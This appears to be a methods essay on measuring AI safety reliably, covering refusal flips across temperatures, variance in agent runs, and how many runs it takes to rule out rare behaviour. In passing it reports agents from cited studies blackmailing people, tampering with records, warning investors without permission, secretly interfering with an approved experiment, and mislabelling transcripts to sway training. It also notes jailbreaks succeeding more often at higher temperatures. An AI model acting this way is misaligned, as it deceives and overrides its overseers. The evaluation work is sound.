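*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often refusals change across seeds and temperatures. It tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests without adversarial strings, taken from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), for a total of 70,080 answers. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer REFUSE, PARTIAL (limited information with warnings) or COMPLY.

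Larsen's *Safety Stability Index* is the share of a request's answers that have its most common label:

SSI = (answers with the most common label) / (all answers)

One request produced 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 compliant ones, so its index is 9/20, or 0.45. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, meaning that fewer than 16 of its 20 answers got the same label. The *flip rate* is the share of requests whose answers did not all get the same label.

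| Model | Flip rate at temperature 0 | At 0.3 | At 0.7 | At 1 | Over all 20 answers | Answers that refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 81.3% |

Flips at temperature 0 can come only from numerical differences or the judge. Larsen partly separated the two by looking at requests where all five temperature-0 answers were identical, so that any flip had to come from the judge. Flips occurred on 1 of 643 such requests for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0, and probably more, since the check covers only requests with five identical answers. The judge ran at its default temperature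 of 1, which likely contributed to these flips.

The instability is concentrated in requests about copyright, such as requests for a passage from a protected book. Larsen identified 112 of these by keyword, and about 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests, 20% of misinformation requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. The models complied with copyright requests 45.9% of the time, perhaps because their training left it unclear whether reproducing a text is harmful. A flip rate of about a quarter therefore doesn't show how often a model's answers change on requests that could lead to someone's death.

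Larsen also found that, for Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label of all 20 answers 92.5% of the time. When the majority was taken over five seeds at a fixed temperature, a single answer matched it 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one answer per request under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

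### How much weight the figures can bear

The majority label that Larsen calls the "ground truth" comes from the same runs as the single answers compared with it. If a tester picks one of 20 answers at random, the chance that it has the majority label is the stability index itself, so the 92.5% is the average index for that model and judge. Suppose a model refuses and complies with equal probability on some request. Neither majority verdict would be correct, yet a single answer would match the majority of its own group of five 69% of the time on average. Likewise, the 98.7% measures agreement among greedy answers, so it doesn't show that they predict what the model does at temperature 1.

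The flip rate also depends on the number of runs. If a model has a 5% chance of complying with a request each time and otherwise refuses, the chance of seeing both labels is 23% in 5 answers, 64% in 20 and 99% in 100. The 18 to 28% range is for 20 answers per request, and more runs would probably raise it. The last flip-rate column in the table is higher than the others partly because it covers four times as many answers.

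The choice of judge matters too. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the answers of two of the models, and the judges agreed on 89.1% of them. Given how often each judge used each label, they would have agreed on about 71% by chance. Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that the judges achieved, was 0.62. Agreement was much lower on the answers that matter most, the 2,915 that Claude labelled COMPLY. The Llama judge gave the same label to 1,417 of them and labelled 940 as refusals.

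The flip rate for these two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5% when the analysis included only answers on which both judges agreed. Merging PARTIAL with COMPLY lowered the average flip rate across all four models from 24.9% to 17.8%, and merging PARTIAL with REFUSE instead lowered it to 11.4%. Some instability remained in every version of the analysis, but its size depended heavily on the labels. All four models are small by current standards, and Larsen leaves open whether larger ones behave the same way.

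### Why a stable model can still be unsafe

A model that complied with every harmful request would have a perfect stability index of 1. Larsen found that Gemma was the most stable model and refused least often. Qwen 3 refused most often and had the highest overall flip rate. Labels were least stable on average at temperature 1, but the compliance rate was also lowest, at 3.0%. Larsen suspects that some answers at that temperature were too incoherent to count as help.

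Higher temperatures can also make a model more harmful. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), attacks on two reasoning models with safety training generally succeeded more often as temperature, top-p and top-k increased. Temperature had the largest effect, and on one set of jailbreak prompts the success rate rose sharply at temperatures above 0.8. A result at one temperature may therefore understate the risk at another.

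Greedy decoding is the most stable setting because it follows a single path through the model's probabilities. Five identical greedy refusals establish that this path ends in a refusal, but not how much probability the harmful paths have. The full results of the earlier comparison by Angell and colleagues show how different the two can be:

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples at temperature 1 |
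|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Under greedy decoding, the last four models failed on five, five, three and one of the 313 requests. Those counts are too close to support a ranking.

The order of two models can reverse as more samples are taken, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the later order is not necessarily the true one. In a made-up example, model X gives a harmful answer 1% of the time on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest, while model Y gives one 0.01% of the time on every request. After 100 samples per request, about 6.3% of requests have produced a harmful answer from X and 1% from Y. After 10,000 samples, about 10% have done so from X and 63% from Y. X now looks much safer, although its average rate is still ten times Y's.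 The share of requests that produce at least one harmful answer is useful for judging what a persistent attacker could obtain, while the average rate is better for judging ordinary use.

### Models whose temperature the tester cannot set

Many tests of frontier models now mix temperatures because some services don't let testers set one. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark for 15 models, uses temperature 0.3 where possible, but Claude Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 did not accept a temperature setting. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), most models ran at temperature 0, while GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 ran at their providers' defaults. If those two models vary more between runs, the temperature difference may be the reason.

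Some smaller models now restrict these settings too. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October, can fail if they set temperature, top-p or top-k. When a request fails, the tester at least knows that the setting did not apply. But DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), says that the service accepts a temperature and ignores it, so a tester could report "temperature 0" for answers sampled at some other value. Testers may also not know the applied value when they use an intermediary. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requested a temperature of 0.5 from Kimi K2.5, whose documentation lists the temperature as fixed. The request went through a gateway that did not report what temperature it had applied.

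Turning off reasoning sometimes lets testers set the temperature again. According to a table on OpenAI's developer forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning effort is "none". But the model then answers without the reasoning that users normally get, so the test still differs from deployment, but in a different way.

Commercial services can also refuse before the model produces anything. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sends 7,664 prompts once each to six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Opus 5 wrote 790 refusals, and a separate classifier that screens incoming prompts blocked another 794. The model's sampler doesn't affect those blocks, so counting them as the model's own refusals would make the model look safer and more consistent than it is.

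The same study drew four more answers per prompt to find prompts that a model refuses only some of the time. Four draws miss most of the prompts that the model almost always or almost never refuses. The chance of seeing both outcomes is 87.5% if the model refuses half the time, but only about 19% if it refuses 95% of the time.

### Choosing the test temperature

The main argument for testing at temperature 0 is that it requires fewer runs. The model gives nearly the same answer to a prompt each time, so two laboratories can compare results using one answer per prompt. A developer can also see whether a patch has changed the model's most probable answer. LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

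Some rankings stay the same when experimenters change the temperature. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) compares safety-training methods using one run at temperature 0, and the same method did best over five runs at temperature 1. *LPG* (2026) compares models that check content against safety policies. Over 15 runs at three temperatures, the uncertainty was at most ±1.34 percentage points, while the best model led by at least 7 points.

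Averages can be this steady even when many individual verdicts change. Suppose a model refuses half the time on 20% of Larsen's 876 requests and always gives the same verdict on the others. Between two one-answer tests at the same temperature, the verdict would change on about 10% of the requests, yet the refusal rate from one test would typically be within about 0.8 percentage points of its expected value. One answer per prompt can therefore be enough to compare average rates when the gaps are large, but it can't show that a particular scenario is safe.

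The argument for testing at deployment settings is that a safety test should estimate what users will encounter. If a service samples at temperature 1, a greedy test measures a different configuration, and Angell and colleagues' results show how much harmful behaviour such a test can miss. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and opposes deterministic inference in general. That seems too strong, because replaying a run exactly is valuable for investigating an incident, and deterministic inference does not stop a tester from sampling with many seeds.

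On balance, deployment settings are better for estimating rates, with greedy runs as a supplement that takes little compute. If customers can choose the temperature, the test should cover the full range available to them, including the maximum. If the provider fixes the temperature, testers are already sampling at the deployment setting, so being unable to change it does little harm to their rate estimates, although it makes failures harder to replay. If a developer follows Larsen's advice and deploys a safety-critical system at temperature 0, a greedy test is the right one.

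A developer can also change the sampler so that greedy results carry over to deployment. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) proposes a service that first checks whether the model's greedy answer begins as a refusal. If it does, the service returns that refusal; otherwise, it starts again with ordinary high-temperature sampling. Apart from numerical differences, a greedy test would show which prompts the service refuses, but the remaining prompts would still need repeated runs.

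## How randomness accumulates in agent runs

An agent's run consists of many model outputs with tool results in between, and each output depends on everything before it. A small early difference can grow because it changes the agent's tool calls, the results they return and the model's input at every later step.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs in which the open model Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the Python web framework Django. Both runs used temperature 0, and their first 93 tokens were identical. After that, the model's plan was to "search for the Paginator class" in the first run and to "check the Django source code" in the second. Its first command searched a single file in the first run and a whole directory in the second. In the first run, the model put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. In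 the second, it read more of the code and solved the task.

Two long runs rarely match at every step. *Agentic Security* (2026), which covers agents that probe software for weaknesses, reports that two customers repeated a scan of unchanged code with an unchanged model and got different numbers of findings. It also shows that if each decision comes out the same way twice with probability at most κ, two runs agree on all L decisions with probability at most κ^L. With κ at 98% and 100 decisions, this bound is 13%. The paper recommends taking decisions away from the sampler over lowering the temperature, and halving the number of decisions raises the bound to 36%. But raising κ from 98% to 99% would raise it by about the same amount, so the better remedy depends on how much the temperature affects κ. Runs that take different steps can still end in the same report.

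### Small risks over many steps

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and has a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful at each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in a run is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Steps are rarely independent. Many offer no opportunity for harm, and an early choice can affect every later step. Suppose each run has 200 steps, and in 1% of runs the agent decides at the start to work around an access restriction, then has a 10% chance of a harmful action at each step. All other runs are harmless. The average chance per step is 0.1%, but only about 1% of runs contain a harmful action, and those runs contain about 20 each.

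If each step in a 200-step run has a 0.1% chance of harm, the run has an 18% chance of containing harm when the steps are independent. Dependence between steps can lower that to 0.1%, if harmful runs are harmful at every step, but can raise it only to 20%, if no run contains more than one harmful step. A tester who knows only the per-step rate therefore can't work out the per-run rate, and should judge complete runs instead.

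Longer runs also tend to be less predictable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split models' errors into bias, which stays the same across runs, and variance, which changes between them. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. Variance made up a larger share of the errors when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The pattern also appeared when they compared longer and shorter runs on the same coding task, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because harder tasks take longer. Their safety questions asked for answers rather than actions, so those results are weaker evidence about agents. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, a tester who runs each scenario once will miss many of them.

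### Randomness from outside the model

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, list ways an agent's environment can also vary, including network delays, rate limits, unstable replies from tools, and the test software's rules for retries and timeouts. They stopped each query after 120 seconds and counted a timeout as a wrong answer. That makes sense for a test of accuracy, but a safety test that looks only for harmful actions would count the same timeout as safe. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use tools, avoids this by reporting incomplete runs separately.

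A token limit can distort a result in the same way. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models acting as judges would mislabel transcripts to influence another model's training. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 50.0% of calls with a limit of 10,000 tokens, and in 74.4% with a limit of 32,000. The lower limit had cut off some calls before the model reached a label.

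Tools can also fail outright. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues injected faults into tools and other services with a probability of 20%. Most of the 15 models they tested handled these faults well, but many were sensitive to harmless rewording of their instructions. According to *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), ambiguous instructions also add variation, since an agent may interpret the same request differently on each attempt.

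In many tests, another language model simulates the user. Its replies are also sampled, and they depend on what the agent has just written, so conversations that start with the same user instructions can soon differ. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that work with images, therefore uses a separate judge to check whether the simulated user behaved coherently.

Context summarisation adds one more random draw if a model writes the summary. Two runs with identical histories can then receive different summaries, and every later step depends on which one the agent got. Bjarnason and colleagues used scaffolds that keep the full history, so their measurements don't include this source of variation.

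### Sixty thousand coding runs

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests. They ran three models in each of two scaffolds, at both the model's recommended temperature and temperature 0. Each of these 12 configurations attempted the whole set ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. The table gives the mean share of problems solved over the ten rounds and the standard deviation, which measures how far a single round's score typically lies from the mean.

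| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Solved at that temperature | Solved at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
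| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Within a configuration, the best and worst rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A new agent that scores 2 or 3 points higher than its predecessor in a single round may therefore be no better. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, a tester needs about nine rounds per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point difference, and 36 for a 1-point difference.

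Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier. Rounding differences on the hardware and variation in the tools kept the standard deviation between 1.0 and 1.8 points, never lower than at the recommended temperature and sometimes higher. The increases may be chance, because a standard deviation estimated from ten rounds is uncertain by about a quarter. One model, DeepSWE-preview, also scored 11 to 15 points lower at temperature 0, so a tester who chose that setting for repeatability would have measured a much weaker agent without getting repeatable runs.

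The runs separated early, often within the first few percent of their tokens. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median position of the first difference between two runs was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. The first difference may be only a harmless synonym, so these figures measure when runs stopped being identical, not when their outcomes were decided.

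### At least one run, or every run

As with refusals, a steady average can hide much larger changes on individual tasks. Two measures reveal these changes. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs on a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed, each averaged over the tasks. For a single task with success probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ.

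In practice, a tester makes more than k runs and works out what share of all possible groups of k would meet the condition. Suppose three of ten runs succeed and k is 5. Of the 252 possible groups of five runs, 21 include no success. The estimate is therefore 231/252, or 91.7%, for pass@5 and zero for pass^5.

DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of problems per attempt at its recommended temperature. Its pass@5, the share of problems solved at least once in five attempts, was 52.9%, and its pass^5, the share solved in all five, was 15.5%. Five runs would therefore include both successes and failures on an average of 37.4% of the problems. For Devstral-2 on nano-agent, the strongest combination, the figure was 27.1%. Retries helped even at temperature 0, where five attempts raised Devstral-2's success on R2E-Gym by 24.9 points, to about 60%.

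Rabanser and colleagues found similar inconsistency on other tasks. They ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the interface allowed it, and scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, while one that fails every time scores a perfect 1, as with Larsen's stability index. Consistency was low in all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

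In a safety test, the meaning of these measures depends on whether "success" means harmful behaviour or its absence. It is clearer to name the event. With five runs on one scenario:

| Chance of harm in one run | Harm in at least one of five | Harm in all five | All five safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | about 1 in 10 billion | 95.1% |
| 20% | 67.2% | 0.03% | 32.8% |
| 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
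| 90% | 99.999% | 59.0% | 0.001% |

Whether an agent causes harm in at least one run matters when an attacker can retry or when a single incident is unacceptable. If the agent causes harm in every run, retries won't remove the behaviour, and a developer can easily reproduce it.

Benchmarks report these quantities under different names. BLINDSPOT's "Fail@k" is the share of scenarios with at least one unsafe completion in k runs. *BARC-Bench* (2026), which gives agents ordinary requests with hidden risks, reports a "safety pass^5", the share of tasks with no violations in any of five attempts. For the same runs and the same judge, Fail@5 and safety pass^5 add up to 100%. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergencies, reports a stricter pass^3 that counts a run only if it stays safe and completes the task. An agent that always stopped and asked the user for a decision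 would score 100% on BARC-Bench's measure and zero on AeroCopilotBench's.

### Repeated runs in agentic safety tests

Lynch and colleagues followed up a 2025 study in which AI agents blackmailed people in simulated companies. They ran each model 20 times in each new scenario and had GPT-5.5 judge the transcripts. In one scenario, a company founder asks an agent to help close down his business, and the files show a suspicious payment to him. GPT-5.5, acting as the agent, tampered with company records in 13 of its 20 runs. With only 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its tampering rate is wide, from about 43% to 82%. In other runs of the same scenario, the model refused to continue or used the founder's laptop to warn the investors without permission. A judge that checked only for record tampering would miss these unauthorized warnings.

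In another scenario, an agent objects to an experiment that its team has approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, but whether it disclosed this varied. It hid the interference in 11 runs and disclosed it in eight. In 12 of the 20 runs, the model said it might be in a test. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 and in four of the remaining eight, but 20 runs are too few to show whether suspecting a test made a difference.

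Some of this variation comes from Petri, the auditing agent that simulated the people and tools in each run and adapted to what the model under test did. The rates therefore describe a model paired with this auditor. Lynch and colleagues found the scenarios by searching for failures in particular models. They consider 20 runs enough to show that a behaviour recurs but too few to rank models.

In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that writes scenarios for a chosen behaviour, plays the user and the tools, and scores each run from 1 to 10. They tested 16 models for four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation, with three sets of 100 runs for each model and behaviour. The share of runs that scored 7 or more mostly changed little between sets. They call the test's configuration file a "seed", but it is unrelated to the sampler's random numbers, and two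 sets with the same "seed" can contain different scenarios.

Scores for individual scenarios were less consistent. Gupta and colleagues repeated 50 scenarios five times each and found that scores varied most where the average was in the middle of the scale. This is partly because a scenario can average close to 1 or 10 only if nearly all its runs score close to 1 or 10. Scores also varied more in longer interactions and when GPT-5 was the judge. GPT-5 often gave the same transcript different scores, whereas the Claude judges were much more consistent.

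*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. It ran the same 60 attack cases, covering 30 categories of risk, three times on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.4 as the model. The number of successful attacks was identical in all three rounds for 16 categories and varied by at most one for 27. These figures overstate the agent's stability, because the categories have only two cases each on average. If every case were a coin toss, about five categories would match exactly and about 22 would vary by at most one. The agent was clearly steadier than that, but a category's total can also stay the same when two cases swap results.

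The smallest variation comes from a test in which randomness can't accumulate. *PASTABench* (2026) shows models 1,139 recorded agent trajectories and tests whether they would interrupt at the right moment. Seven open models each took the test eight times at temperature 0.7, with different random seeds. Most standard deviations were below one percentage point, and the largest was 1.22 points. Because the models couldn't affect what the recorded agents did next, these figures aren't suitable as error margins for agents that act.

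### What coding results can tell a safety tester

Agent runs should diverge in safety tests the same way they do in coding tests, because the divergence depends on how agents work, not on the task's subject. They should diverge early and vary somewhat even at temperature 0. But the size of the variation in coding tests doesn't predict its size in safety tests, because it depends on how often the tested behaviour occurs and how many scenarios the test contains.

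If N scenarios all have the same rate p and the runs are independent, the standard deviation of the average rate measured in a single round is √(p(1 − p)/N). For model A from earlier, which fails 1% of the time on each of 100 scenarios, this is about 1 point. That is smaller than for many of the coding agents, but as large as the rate itself. Model B has the same average rate, but its standard deviation is zero because it always fails on the same single scenario.

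Random variation affects coding scores and safety results differently. To fix a bug, an agent has to get many steps right, so an unusual choice along the way usually hurts its score. A single harmful action is enough to fail a safety test, and an unusual choice may lead to one. Automated tests can show whether a bug is gone, but deciding whether an agent deceived someone usually takes a judge, whose errors add to the variation.

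### Replay and fixed seeds

Fixing the seed for the model's random draws can help an investigator reproduce an agent's run, but the model service must also be perfectly repeatable. Every tool result, time stamp and reply from a simulated user must be the same as before.

Saving the complete transcript is easier and often more useful. An investigator can give the model the recorded history up to a chosen step and sample many continuations from there. Suppose an agent deletes its logs in 3% of continuations that start just before it reads a certain email, and in 40% of those that start just after. The email then accounts for most of the risk, and the investigator could not have learned this by replaying the original run exactly. Petri can roll a conversation back in this way. The method works properly only if the saved history contains everything the model could see, including any hidden reasoning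 that the interface keeps between steps.

In many computer simulations, using the same seeds for two systems makes the comparison more precise, because both get the same lucky and unlucky draws, which cancel when one result is subtracted from the other. This would help in comparing two agents only if shared seeds made their outcomes positively correlated. Suppose each agent causes harm in 10% of runs on a scenario, and a tester runs each one 100 times. With independent runs, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard deviation of about 4.2 percentage points. If shared seeds gave the paired outcomes a correlation of 0.9, it would fall to 1.3 points.

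Language models are unlikely to produce such a correlation. Two models compute different probabilities, so the same random numbers soon give them different texts. After that, the thousandth random number might determine a file name in one agent's run and whether the other agent asks for permission. Even at temperature 0, with no random draws, two runs of the same model typically diverged within a few dozen tokens in the nano-agent runs described above. A tester who assumed that shared seeds had cancelled out the random variation would therefore report too small an error margin.

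Testers can still give both models the same scenarios and fix some outside events in advance, for example by making the third call to the calendar fail in every run. Each model then needs its own independent runs on each scenario.

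## How many runs it takes to find or rule out a rare behaviour

Finding out whether a behaviour ever occurs takes far fewer runs than measuring how often it occurs. The number of runs needed is easiest to calculate when each run on a scenario independently has the same probability p of showing the behaviour. That is a reasonable assumption if every run starts in a fresh conversation with a new seed and the configuration stays the same.

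| Per-scenario rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour | Runs to estimate the rate with a standard error of 10% of its value | Runs per model to tell the rate from half that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 900 | 432 |
| 1% | 299 | 9,900 | 4,670 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 99,900 | 47,000 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 100 million | 47 million |

### Seeing the behaviour at least once

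All n runs miss the behaviour with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one sighting, this must be 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

At a rate of 1%, that is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the tester needs 299 runs. For a small rate p, the number of runs needed is close to 3/p.

A tester who only wants to know whether the behaviour occurs can stop at the first sighting. If the behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, a search capped at 299 runs takes about 95 runs on average.

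The tester has to put a value for p into the formula before anyone has measured it, so they choose the lowest rate worth catching. That choice largely determines how long the testing takes. If an agent's run takes ten minutes and the runs go one after another, 2,995 runs take three weeks and three million take 57 years. Testers usually have to estimate rates indirectly when measuring them would take millions of runs.

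### What a clean result rules out

If n runs have all been clean, the same equation, solved for p, gives an upper limit on the rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is known as the *rule of three*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set it out for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series.

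| Clean runs | Exact 95% upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.030% |

At 95% confidence, a single clean run rules out only rates above 95%. Lynch and colleagues ran each of their agent scenarios 20 times, so a model that never misbehaved in one scenario could still have a true rate of almost 14% in it. According to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), practitioners are commonly advised to build test suites of 10 to 50 cases. Such a suite can find frequent failures, but even if the cases were independent draws, a clean result would be consistent with an average rate of 6% or more.

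The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of tests of that length would produce no instances of the behaviour. This doesn't mean the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on which rates were plausible beforehand. The limit also isn't an estimate of the true rate, which may be one in a billion for a model with a limit of 3%.

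Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, correct another misreading, that three is a reasonable upper limit for the number of failures in a future sample. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible before testing, then after n clean runs there is about a 6% chance of more than three failures in the next n runs, so a 95% limit would have to be four.

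### Measuring a rate and comparing two models

If a behaviour has a true rate of p, the rate observed over n runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which measures how far it typically falls from p. Dividing by p gives the relative standard error, which for rare behaviour is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. To reduce the relative standard error to 10%, a tester needs about 100 failures and therefore about 100/p runs. At a rate of 1%, that is roughly 10,000 runs, and the 95% interval would be about 0.8% to 1.2%.

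Many safety decisions don't need that much precision. About four failures give a relative standard error of 50%, which is often enough to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 10%. At a rate of 1%, observing four failures takes about 400 runs.

Comparing two models is harder, because both measured rates are uncertain. The usual calculation for the number of runs per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

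The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the models are equally safe, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, each model needs 4,670 runs, which should produce about 47 failures from one and 23 from the other. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure, and 3,679 for a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement.

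Kaur simulated one-sided tests with the same numbers of prompts as existing prompt sets. With 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the chance of detecting a fall in the harmful rate from 1% to 0.5% was 22.6%, so a developer who made that improvement would miss it about three times in four. With 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest of the eight sets in the study, the chance of detecting it was 59.3%.

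With only a handful of failures, the formula's normal approximation is unreliable. Suppose one model fails in 0 of 100 runs and another in 3 of 100. Fisher's exact test gives a 12% probability that all three failures would land on the second model if chance alone distributed them among the 200 runs. The probability is 25% if the tester would also have counted the opposite result, with all three on the first model. A Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand gives a 94% probability that the second model has the higher rate.

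In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) prefer the Bayesian calculation for small tests. They point out that Fisher's test matches a Bayesian analysis that starts by assuming one model is perfect and the other is as bad as possible, which helps explain why the test is so conservative. The 94% also depends on an odd starting assumption, that a failure rate of 60% is as plausible as one of 1%, which few people would accept.

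### Why the usual interval fails near zero

The confidence interval in most textbooks relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent draws follow a roughly normal distribution. For an observed rate r in n runs, it is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

If no run fails, r is zero and so is the width of the normal interval, which wrongly implies that 100 clean runs prove the behaviour never occurs. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed runs, also gives an interval of zero width, because resampling 100 passes produces only passes. Bowyer and colleagues show that on a 20-question tool-use test, some normal intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

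More runs fix the problem more slowly than one might expect. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the nominal 95% interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 runs, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes from tests with exactly one failure, which make up about 15% of all tests. The interval from such a test reaches up to about 2.958/n, which is just above 0.5% at n = 591 and just below it at n = 592, so it contains the true rate with 591 runs and misses it with 592.

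In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time at 100 questions. That figure is an average over true rates drawn evenly from 0 to 100%, of which only about one in a hundred was below 1%. At a true rate of 0.1%, about 90% of 100-run tests produce no failures and give a zero-width interval at 0%, so the interval contains the true rate less than 10% of the time.

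Better methods are available in standard software:

| 95% interval | 0 failures in 100 runs | 2 failures in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% to 0% | −0.077% to 0.48% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.70% | 0.055% to 0.73% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 3.62% | 0.024% to 0.72% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.025% to 3.59% | 0.062% to 0.72% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0% to 2.47% | 0.042% to 0.64% |

The Wilson interval also uses a normal approximation, but it calculates the spread from each candidate rate instead of the observed one, so it does not shrink to zero width when no failures are observed. Clopper–Pearson uses exact binomial probabilities. For k failures in n runs, it includes every rate at which k or fewer failures and k or more failures each have at least a 2.5% probability. The Bayesian intervals start from a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each rate was before the test,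 and contain the middle 95% of the updated distribution. With a uniform prior, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k).

When the behaviour never appears in 100 runs, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 3.62%. This is higher than the 2.95% given earlier because a two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% error at each end. A tester who reports only an upper limit can use 2.95%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for small samples. Both consider Clopper–Pearson too wide for ordinary use. For an upper limit on harmful behaviour, though, Clopper–Pearson's guarantee of at least 95% coverage is worth the small extra width. In the 2-in-1,000 example, its upper end is no higher than Wilson's.

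Near zero, the other methods also err in different directions. Brown and colleagues found that the Wilson interval's coverage can fall to about 84% when the true rate is near 0.18/n, because its lower limit after one failure is too high. This error overstates the harm. The Jeffreys upper limit after a test with no failures is too low, which is more dangerous because it understates the harm. Brown and colleagues suggest replacing it with the Clopper–Pearson limit.

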